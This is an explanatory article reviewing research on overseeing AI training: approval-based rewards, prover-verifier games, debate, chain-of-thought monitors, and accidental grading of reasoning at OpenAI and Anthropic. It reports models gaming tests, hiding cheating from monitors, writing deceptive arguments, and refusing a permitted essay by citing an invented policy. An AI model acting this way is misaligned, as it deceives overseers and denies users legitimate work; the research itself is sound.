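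Karnofsky's safeguard addresses a danger that develops gradually. An AI might take a small action that gains it money or influence, do better at its task as a result, and receive a reward from people who didn't notice what it had done. Over many rounds, this could train the AI to seek power skilfully and covertly. Byrnes agrees that not basing rewards on an action's results would prevent this.

But he also expects the audits to train a lesser form of manipulation. An AI that explains its proposals will score better if the explanations are convincing, so they may become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the auditors can't check. The same pressure can produce persuasive but wrong solutions to maths problems. Karnofsky replies that making proposals look better than they are is not the kind of tendency that leads to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes is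 inclined to accept this. Karnofsky's reply is about catastrophe, though, and doesn't show that the explanations are reliable evidence of how the AI reasoned.

Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree more about the risk that an AI behaves well throughout training and seizes power later. An auditor judges a proposal partly by its likely effects, so an AI that predicts those effects will better predict the auditor's score. Byrnes thinks training could therefore strengthen the AI's preferences about the future, as long as they never conflict with getting a good audit. They might conflict in a new situation, where a single action could do irreversible harm. Karnofsky agrees that this could happen but thinks it is noticeably less likely than harm from rewarding unintended outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that their method removes an incentive for multi-step hacking, and say a model might still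 do it for other reasons.

### The cost of ignoring results

Byrnes's strongest objection is that such an AI would accomplish little, because training rewards it for making its next proposal look good, not for making the project succeed. He imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but an auditor would need to know the design in detail to see why. The auditor would also have to prefer it to thousands of similar questions that contribute nothing, which could take as much work as redoing the project up to that point.

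Requests for information are also hard to judge. The AI might say it is unsure about a laser safety rule and propose buying the official standard for $225. The auditor can judge whether a person would be unsure, but not whether the AI is, so the reward favours requests that seem informative over requests that resolve the AI's own uncertainty.

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which baffled expert players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no judge would have seen its value in advance. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where developers can still notice and correct most hacking. They present it as preparation for systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

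It is uncertain how much this kind of approval would reduce an agent's performance. Byrnes himself thinks it might not reduce the performance of today's AI at all, and might even improve it. His forecast assumes future systems that learn more like a brain than like a language model. Rohin Shah, the senior author on *MONA*, expects a judge's occasional mistakes to make an agent inefficient but not useless. If the judge wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu page, it can approve going back at the next step. He would also let the judge see the immediate effect of each action. That answers the objection for small, reversible actions, but it doesn't help an auditor recognise the right question about bolts. The experiments don't settle the matter, because the tasks with language models had only two steps and needed little context to judge.

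### Where the judge's foresight comes from

An approval score can guide a long task only if it contains some information about consequences. Farquhar and colleagues rank the possible sources of that information roughly from safest to least safe.

| Basis for approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Whether the action fits the judge's own plan for finishing the task | It excludes plans the judge could not carry out |
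| The judge's prediction of how useful the action will be | It excludes good plans the judge cannot follow |
| A prediction from a more capable source, such as a prediction market | The source may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| The result when the judge finishes the task, in a simulator or for real | The model may steer the judge into completing a hack |
| The result when the model finishes the task in a simulator | It restores most of the incentives of ordinary training |
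| The real result | It is the same as ordinary training |

In one test in the loan environment, the judge finished the task before giving its approval. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and approval depended on whether that decision was right. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality in its decisions. Multi-step hacking had returned, even though the summary received no reward from the model's own later steps. Approval protects against such hacks only when it reflects whether the plan makes sense to the judge, so basing it on a simulated outcome removes the protection.

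*MONA* also shows mathematically that a perfectly optimised MONA model will earn at least as much reward as an expert if the approval for each action equals the future reward the expert would go on to earn from there. If the expert is the best possible, the model will be too. This guarantee assumes that the judge can already estimate those future rewards correctly.

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers could supply such estimates because they first computed the ideal behaviour and derived the approval from it. When they added random errors, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to perform well, and longer horizons make hacking more likely. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon that gave good performance without hacking, but they had to know what the hack was to check this.

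Heath replaced the exact approval with a learned judge made of two simple classifiers. One predicted whether a move belonged to intended behaviour, the other predicted whether it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. The best run produced no hacking, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. It had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to hack, so the result doesn't show that the learned judge was safe. More training might have increased the intended behaviour or brought back the hacking.

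Approval replaces observed consequences as the source of reward, but the judge can still use what it knows about likely consequences. Experts can approve or reject a proposed vaccine policy today based on what they believe it will do, and their judgment can serve as a training signal. If they consistently overrate one kind of policy, the model will learn to propose it, and the eventual results will not correct the model through its reward. A developer could retrain the judge as results arrive, but the consequences of the model's own actions would then affect its reward again, though more slowly, and restore some of the incentive that MONA was meant to remove.

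## Writing solutions that a weaker checker can follow

A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. If every step is written down and valid, the conclusion holds even if the author guessed it first. For such solutions, it therefore matters less whether the written steps describe how the model reached its answer. The main risk is that the checker misjudges the solution, because a reader who could not have written it may be unable to tell whether it is right.

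### The prover-verifier game

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained models to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. They first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for right answers to school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

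The game adds a small verifier, a model that scores how likely a solution is to be right. In the main run, it had a thousandth of the computing power of the prover, the model that writes the solutions. The prover has two roles, set by its prompt. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the deceptive role it should write incorrect ones that do. Each round works as follows:

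1. The researchers train a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. In the first round, all the solutions come from the original prover.
2. They train a fresh copy of the prover against this verifier, with a random role for each problem.
3. They add the new prover's solutions, half of them right and half wrong, to the verifier's training data for the next round.

Each new verifier therefore learns from the tricks that fooled earlier ones. To calculate the prover's reward, a program subtracts the average verifier score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. Any solution below the average earns −1. A solution above it earns its adjusted score if its correctness suits the role, and loses that amount if not. With invented scores that average 1, four solutions would earn the following:

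| Solution | Verifier's score | Adjusted score | Reward if helpful | Reward if deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but very convincing | 3 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Right and convincing | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Right but hard to follow | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A correct solution that the verifier can't follow earns no more reward than an unconvincing wrong one, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that are clear as well as correct.

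Over successive rounds, the deceptive prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that scored as well as right ones. Its early solutions had several obvious mistakes, while later ones had subtler flaws, such as translating a phrase into the wrong equation. The helpful prover solved more problems, and people with the same 45-second limit became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions. By the end, people could check its solutions as well as they could check the original model's, although the trained prover was much more accurate. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model also helped people. People became worse at spotting errors in the deceptive prover's solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

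The method worked with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. With a verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

### The price of legibility

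The legible prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only on right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest their experiment may overstate this tax, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its proof. A second model could instead rewrite a more accurate model's working as a readable proof.

The game also requires a known answer to every training problem, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that legibility learned on such problems would carry over to problems without known answers, but they did not test this, and they used only one fairly easy set of problems.

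In their game the verifier saw one solution at a time. Later work has trained models through debate, in which two models argue before a judge and can point out each other's mistakes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a gain in judge accuracy that earlier attempts at debate training had not achieved. On maths problems, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compared debate with rewarding a single model according to a language-model judge's score. The single model's score kept rising while its true accuracy peaked and then fell, and debate reduced this problem. However, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate was better than one-sided advice only for judges above a certain level of capability.

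### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when the reward approximates human approval without a full check of the answer. One seven-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and wrote an argument for its choice. Another model of similar size wrote programs for difficult coding problems.

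For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of such arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, they imitated human reviewers, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark's full set.

The researchers then gave 35 people up to three minutes to judge each answer, and gave 10 engineering and computer science students up to ten minutes to judge each program. They paid the judges more for correct verdicts and did not tell them whether an output came from before or after training.

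| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After the model was trained on ratings of arguments, reviewers made more errors than they would have by tossing a coin. Those ratings came from people with no time limit, so careful feedback did not prevent the model from learning to mislead hurried reviewers. The experiment does not show how well unhurried reviewers would have done.

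The question-answering models learned to select or invent evidence and to write consistent arguments for false conclusions. The coding model's programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Some passed every test a reviewer wrote and were still wrong. The researchers had not designed the rewards to encourage deception. An existing detection method did no better than chance here, although it had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

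### Judges that reason before scoring

A developer could replace hurried reviewers with a model that reasons at length before giving a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on general requests, including essay writing. The judges saw only the finished responses, not a chain of thought.

The researchers used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen models to reproduce its scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, having been trained to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. The researchers then used the small judges' scores to train three other models and had the reference judge score those models' responses.

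Every model trained with an immediate judge eventually exploited it. The small judge's scores rose towards 9 while the reference judge's scores fell, and a larger immediate judge only delayed this. With the reasoning judges, both sets of scores rose. The reference judge's scores increased slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rapidly, so the training appeared to succeed.

The researchers discovered the problem by reading the outputs themselves. In one example, a user requested at least 350 words on which personal habits to change to become successful. The trained model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, refused, citing a supposed platform policy against writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a note praising the refusal, and the text of an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had requested. The researchers found this strategy consistently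 across about 100 outputs.

The reference judge gave such refusals high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. In a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained Llama model to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which ranked the Llama model above the newer Gemini 2.5. Since OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, they may share weaknesses that a judge from another developer would not have.

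Agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of responses did not predict which judges would remain reliable in training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, an immediate judge with a marking guide for each request scored 89.7, and the best reasoning judge scored 89.3. Training with the immediate judge still led to the familiar pattern of rising training scores and falling reference scores. As with step scores in mathematics, training produces kinds of response that are new to the judge.

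### A long argument with one hidden flaw

Even a careful judge with help from an honest expert can fail to find an error in a long argument. Researchers had hoped that debate would solve this. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an argument that is short for an AI can become too long to write out in steps a person can check. In a recursive debate, the debaters therefore split a claim into smaller ones, pursue only one, and repeat until they reach a claim the judge can decide. The honest debater was supposed to steer the debate towards the flaw.

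In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that a dishonest debater can prevent this by making an argument whose flaw neither side can find. They call these obfuscated arguments. Suppose the question is whether 8,633 is prime. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so the honest debater knows that it isn't. The dishonest debater insists that it is, and offers four claims:

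1. It has no factor from 2 to 23.
2. It has no factor from 24 to 46.
3. It has no factor from 47 to 69.
4. It has no factor from 70 to 92.

Together the claims would prove that 8,633 is prime, because if it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and 92. Each looks plausible and three are true, but the fourth is false because 8,633 is 89 × 97. Anyone can find this mistake with a calculator. If the number were instead the product of two primes hundreds of digits long, no known method could find its factors in a reasonable time. The honest debater would still know that one claim was false but would have to guess which. If the dishonest debater split the range into two equally suspicious halves ten times, the honest one would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing correctly every time.

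Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to succeed, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find and so not be reassured when nobody finds one. They also describe a more general way to defend a false claim *F*. The debater chooses a related statement *A* that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserts *A* and also asserts that if *A* is true, so is *F*. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If *A* is true, it is the second, and otherwise it is the first. The debater can split each assertion in a similar way, and after ten rounds the argument has 1,024 steps, only one of which is false.

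Barnes and Christiano had human debaters argue about physics problems in front of human judges. As far as the two could tell, a debater could construct a misleading argument of this kind for every problem they were studying. Honest arguments looked fairly similar. Some already had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater.

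If one side says an argument has a flaw somewhere and the other says it doesn't, the judge has no clear way to decide. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or robust enough that a few errors would not overturn it.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. An estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly. The prover earns a reward for correctly identifying errors in the estimates, and the estimator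 loses the same amount.

In a simplified version with one round and four subclaims, suppose that one subclaim is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says the estimate is too low, it gains 0.25 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.75 when it is false:

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

The prover's average reward for the obfuscated argument is zero. If it knew that all four subclaims were true, its reward would be 0.25 every time. The estimator only has to express the right amount of doubt, and the prover has to show that the doubt is misplaced.

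The guarantee for honest provers rests on two assumptions. The first is that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its own argument. The second, called stability, limits how much the conclusion depends on any one subclaim. If each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

where a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to remove that majority, so *ρ* is 4 however many studies there are. In a proof that needs all of its steps, *ρ* can be as large as the number of steps.

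Stability also determines how efficiently the method can train a model. In an ordinary recursive debate with six rounds and four subclaims in each, random choices would reach a single flaw in about one of every 4⁶, or 4,096, debates. If *ρ* is 2, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal is on the order of 2⁶, or 64.

An honest prover with a stable argument can earn a positive average reward against any estimator. A suitable estimator can limit a dishonest prover's reward even when the argument is unstable, using computation comparable to the prover's. But it does this by rating all unstable arguments as doubtful, including correct ones. The protocol therefore rejects the false argument with 1,024 necessary steps, but may also reject a true argument of the same form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and their protocol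 for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training will find it, because the procedure in the proof requires the true answers. The required computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round. The theorem also assumes that humans judge the final claims correctly, so it does not address systematic human mistakes. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original main theorem, which defined stability incorrectly. Experiments with the protocol are at an early stage. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with the protocol on long texts with checkable answers, and they present the results as a study of misaligned incentives.

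### Judging arguments that have no checkable answer

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to teach a model to judge arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety strategy as experts do. The researchers used expert-scored critiques of such arguments to train Qwen 3.6-27B to read a critique and give it a score from 0 to 9 without first writing out its reasoning.

The trained judge ranked critiques it had not trained on more like the experts did, closing about half of the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test, among critiques that experts had rated 0.1 or lower, the original model gave a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of those written by models and 10% of those written by people. The trained judge scored none of them that high.

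The original model may have been rewarding fluent or confident writing. However, the researchers had used other models to filter the model-written critiques, which may have left a higher share of critiques that models overrate. The trained judge kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had not simply memorised the original phrasing. It could still be relying on other superficial features that survive rewording.

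The researchers have not yet used this judge to train a model to write arguments, and they expect reward hacking to be a major challenge when they do. Liu and colleagues' judges also agreed closely with their reference on ordinary responses, but they still rewarded fabricated refusals. Anyone who read those refusals could see the problem, but even the experts whose ratings trained the judge might miss a subtle flaw in a philosophical argument.

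## Putting a reader of the chain of thought into the reward

Reviewers who see only a model's finished work can miss its attempts to cheat. The model's chain of thought may reveal them, so developers use monitors, which are models that read another model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. A developer could also use a monitor in training, by reducing the model's reward whenever the monitor flags its reasoning. The effect depends on how much the chain of thought reveals to begin with, and on whether the penalty makes the model cheat less or only mention its cheating less.

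### Testing what a chain of thought leaves out

Researchers cannot list everything that influences a model's answer, so they plant an influence and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, or an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

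Chen and colleagues at Anthropic developed this into a larger test in 2025. *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary of their work, describes the procedure:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. A separate copy of the model answers the same question with a hint, such as "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is [A]".
3. If the second copy gives the hinted answer and the first did not, the researchers infer that the hint influenced it.
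4. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checks whether the chain of thought refers to the hint.

The six kinds of hint ranged from a user's tentative suggestion to a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The admission rate is the share of influenced answers whose chain of thought mentions the hint. For example, if a hint changes 40 answers and the chain of thought mentions it in 10 of them, the rate is 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 25%, and DeepSeek-R1's was 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. OpenAI has since used the same design to test whether a monitor can identify from the chain of thought why a model's behaviour changed.

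Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Admission rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's training method and family predicted its rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to admit using hints that presented an option as their own earlier answer, doing so 35.5% of the time. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a judge who reads only the final answer would miss most of them.

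The rates also depend on who or what does the checking. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test treats an incomplete account as an unfaithful one. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a model may omit a hint simply because mentioning it doesn't help the model reach an answer.

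An innocent omission still deprives a monitor of information it needs. But omissions may be less common where they matter most. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints to logic puzzles 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

### When training rewards only the result

Chen and colleagues also tested whether outcome feedback would make models admit more often that they had used hints. Rewarding correct answers raised the admission rate modestly, but the improvement levelled off. When training instead rewarded models for exploiting hints, without grading their chains of thought, they used the hints more often and admitted it less than 2% of the time.

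*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that outcome training could make chains of thought more informative early in training, but only with suitable data. Varied tasks and examples of following instructions were particularly important. Improving reasoning performance did not by itself make models more transparent. The researchers attribute the gains in informativeness mainly to models giving less varied responses and paying more attention to the prompt. They found less evidence that answers had come to depend more on the written reasoning.

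Training on a flawed outcome reward can make cheating hard to detect from the chain of thought. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on three tasks whose rewards contradicted the instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the reward favored responses that exceeded it. By the end of training, the models cheated in 87% of attempts on average, and a monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating. Some responses to the word-limit task were three times too long, while their chains of thought mainly discussed staying within the limit.

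Yan and Hewitt suggest that models reason mainly about what the prompt asks them to do. They therefore had a language model work out and describe what the reward favoured, and added that description to the prompts during training. The models then discussed the actual reward more openly in their chains of thought, and monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes an alternative by Turpin and colleagues, who trained models to admit explicitly when they exploit a reward.

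Writing a long response or following a hint takes little planning, but a model may need its chain of thought as working memory to cheat in more complicated ways. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, considers even an unfaithful chain of thought useful to a monitor when the model has to reason to succeed. The coding agents in OpenAI's main experiment often faced such tasks.

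### Cheating on coding tests

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published this experiment in 2025, and OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* presented it to a general audience. The blogger thezvi quotes the findings at length in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. The researchers were training a reasoning model to work on real software. A typical task was to repair a function, and the reward depended on whether the code passed a set of tests.

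The model found ways to pass the tests without repairing anything. In one case it got the solution by decompiling files accidentally left in the project. In another it wrote a program that searched the project for the test file and looked up the value to return. Ending the program early with a success signal and telling the testing software to skip the tests were two simpler tricks that became common. These attempts earned the same reward as real repairs, so training made them more frequent. OpenAI eventually stopped both tricks by manually changing the training environment.

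The researchers used GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, as the monitor, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Disciplining Chatbots for Lying Just Makes Them Worse*. GPT-4o could be far more accurate when it read the chain of thought than when it saw only the agent's actions. A command that skips a test may have a legitimate purpose, but the agent's real purpose often appeared in the chain of thought. Still, thezvi wondered why the actions-only monitor didn't catch more of these simple tricks. The size of the advantage may therefore depend partly on how well the researchers set up that monitor.

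### Adding the monitor's verdict

Baker and colleagues then compared two ways of training the agent. In the baseline run, its reward depended only on the tests. In the other run, the agent was still rewarded for passing the tests, but it lost reward if the monitor found an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. The researchers chose a form of cheating that was easy to detect without the monitor, so they could count how often each agent actually cheated.

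The baseline agent cheated more and more as training continued. At relatively low levels of training, adding the monitor's verdict to the reward produced an agent that was more capable than the baseline and cheated no more. This resembles the useful half of the invented example in the opening section, where rejecting the 40 shortcuts disclosed in the accounts left mostly sound repairs.

With further training, the agent learned to cheat without revealing it in its chain of thought. It cheated less than the baseline agent but still fairly often, and the monitor no longer detected it. This resembles the other half of the invented example, where about 17% of attempts still took a shortcut and no account mentioned one.

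Light and strong pressure here differ mainly in the amount of training, not in the penalty. The same reward was useful at first and became harmful later. As in the invented example, nobody could have told from the monitor's flags when that happened. OpenAI knew only because it had an independent count of the cheating.

According to thezvi, both agents eventually became worse at solving tasks honestly, because cheating remained the best way to earn the reward. The monitor's penalty did not fix the faulty tests. Baker and colleagues also tried leaving the monitor out of training and using it afterwards to discard suspicious attempts, but thezvi says this did not help much.

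### Whether to leave the chain of thought alone

Baker and colleagues recommended against applying strong pressure to the chains of thought of advanced reasoning models until researchers understand the effects better. thezvi's stricter rule is that developers should train only on a model's output and never on anything they use to inspect how the model produced it. Small improvements in behaviour would not be worth losing the ability to detect serious misbehaviour.

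The stricter rule is hard to follow completely. If developers repair only the faulty tests where a monitor has detected cheating, the next model could still learn to exploit the faults the monitor missed. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it. User ratings can create similar pressure if users see the chain of thought before rating.

Developers may also alter the chain of thought for reasons unrelated to cheating. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later OpenAI paper, lists penalties for long reasoning among the practices that could make the chain of thought less informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured the effect of such a penalty on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Another model rated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning from 0 to 4 for how complete and understandable it was. On difficult science questions, the average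 rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 over 200 training steps. This drop is much smaller than the near-total loss of detection in OpenAI's experiment, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

Avoiding all of these pressures would not guarantee an honest chain of thought. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, responded to OpenAI's results by warning that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could still leave its plans out.

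### How much pressure is too much

OpenAI's experiment used coding tasks with tests that the agent could exploit, and the monitor did not learn during training. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said the main lesson was about training against a static monitor. Retraining the monitor on new forms of cheating might keep it accurate for longer. Kirchner and colleagues similarly retrained the verifier in their game, but they relied on known answers, which developers would lack for tasks whose results can't be checked.

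Later experiments at OpenAI found no comparable loss. OpenAI published them after discovering that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models. Researchers deliberately rewarded particular features of the chain of thought, such as sounding more confident, but these features did not change substantially under various amounts of training. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research considers this compelling evidence for the features OpenAI tested. Other features may respond at different speeds. For example, a model might stop mentioning a harmful goal that it had rarely mentioned before, without any visible change in the rest of its reasoning.

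The results are hard to compare because researchers have no agreed measure of pressure. The number of training attempts is not enough, since a chain of thought may determine most of the reward in one experiment and almost none in another. Redwood Research uses a rough estimate that accounts for both:

equivalent attempts = number of attempts × (spread of reward due to the chain of thought / total spread of reward)

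Here, spread means the standard deviation. Suppose a developer trains on ten million attempts, and the spread due to the chain of thought is one ten-thousandth of the total. By this estimate, the pressure equals that of 1,000 attempts in which the chain of thought accounts for all the variation in reward.

The estimate assumes a simple training algorithm and small updates, and Redwood Research knows of no strong evidence against it. To get a safe limit from it, researchers would also need to know how many equivalent attempts it takes to change each kind of admission, and a more capable model might need fewer. The largest companies train on so many attempts that even a weak influence could add up to more pressure than most published experiments have applied.

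### Repairing a chain of thought after training

Anwar and colleagues tested whether further training could restore a monitor's lost ability to detect cheating. They started with a version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B that, after earlier training against a monitor, cheated on short programming problems without admitting it. Its behavior shows that the problem can occur outside OpenAI's models and tasks. But because the researchers chose this version for how often it hid its cheating, it can't be used to estimate how often such training fails.

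Their method rewards chains of thought that help predict the model's output. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. Each chain of thought then receives the reward

log(*p* / average *p*) / length of the output

where *p* is the probability of its output given that chain of thought, and the average is over all the chains of thought for the question. With invented numbers, suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.275, so the logarithm is about 1.07. If the output has the same probability after all four, the logarithm is zero, because knowing which one the model wrote does not help predict the output.

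This reward does not depend on the monitor's verdict, so the model does not learn to evade a particular monitor. The model could still earn the reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning. Anwar and colleagues discourage this with a penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought.

| | Cheating | Correct solutions | Cheating that the monitor caught | False alarms among other attempts |
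|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Prediction reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Prediction reward and penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The full method made cheating rarer and easier to detect. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating that remained. Without the penalty, the monitor caught a larger share of the cheating but also flagged a fifth of the attempts in which the model had not cheated.

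Anwar and colleagues argue that their approach can prepare a model for monitoring tasks that developers have not anticipated. They note that earlier work rewarded models directly when a monitor judged them correctly, with limited and inconsistent gains. But a chain of thought could make an output highly predictable without explaining it, for example by including a complete draft of the program but no reason for choosing it.

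## The accidental grading of chains of thought at OpenAI and Anthropic

In OpenAI's experiment with coding agents, researchers deliberately let a monitor's assessment of the chain of thought affect the reward, and the agents learned to cheat without writing about it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that they had accidentally exposed chains of thought to graders, the programs or models that score training attempts. These mistakes were in effect an unplanned experiment on frontier models, with few of the comparisons a planned one would include.

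A model's chain of thought can affect a grader's score even if nobody asks the grader to assess it. Suppose a model writes in its chain of thought that it guessed a sales figure, then presents the figure confidently in its report. A grader that sees only the report might give the attempt 8 out of 10, while one that also sees the admission might give it 5. Training with the second grader would favour attempts that leave out the admission, including those that still guess.

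### What the graders saw

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a note to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety document published with the model, stating that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a breach of that practice in its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had given reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of training episodes. In some cases this code included preference models, which learn to score responses from people's or other models' preferences. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

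Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier incidents. In one, a separate error exposed chains of thought to the graders in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. In the other, chains of thought from Claude Opus 4 reached the graders, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this. The article also praises OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward.

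OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. It found the problem after building a system that automatically detects when graders can see chains of thought and running it on past training runs. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a short online summary, lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, several GPT-5 Instant models, and mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. According to the summary, the affected share of training was fairly small for each model, and GPT-5.5 was unaffected. Redwood Research puts the share for GPT-5.4 Thinking at 1.5% of attempts.

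Anthropic disclosed further exposure in its August 2026 risk report. According to the financial site Webull, the company estimated that this affected at least 2.7% of episodes for two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Redwood Research argues that a person who read 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have caught the 8% error, provided that the person knew to look for it. If a share *s* of attempts is affected, the chance of finding at least one in 100 independent samples is 1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁰⁰. Applied to the disclosed shares, this gives:

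| Models | Share of attempts affected | Chance that 100 samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | over 99.9% |
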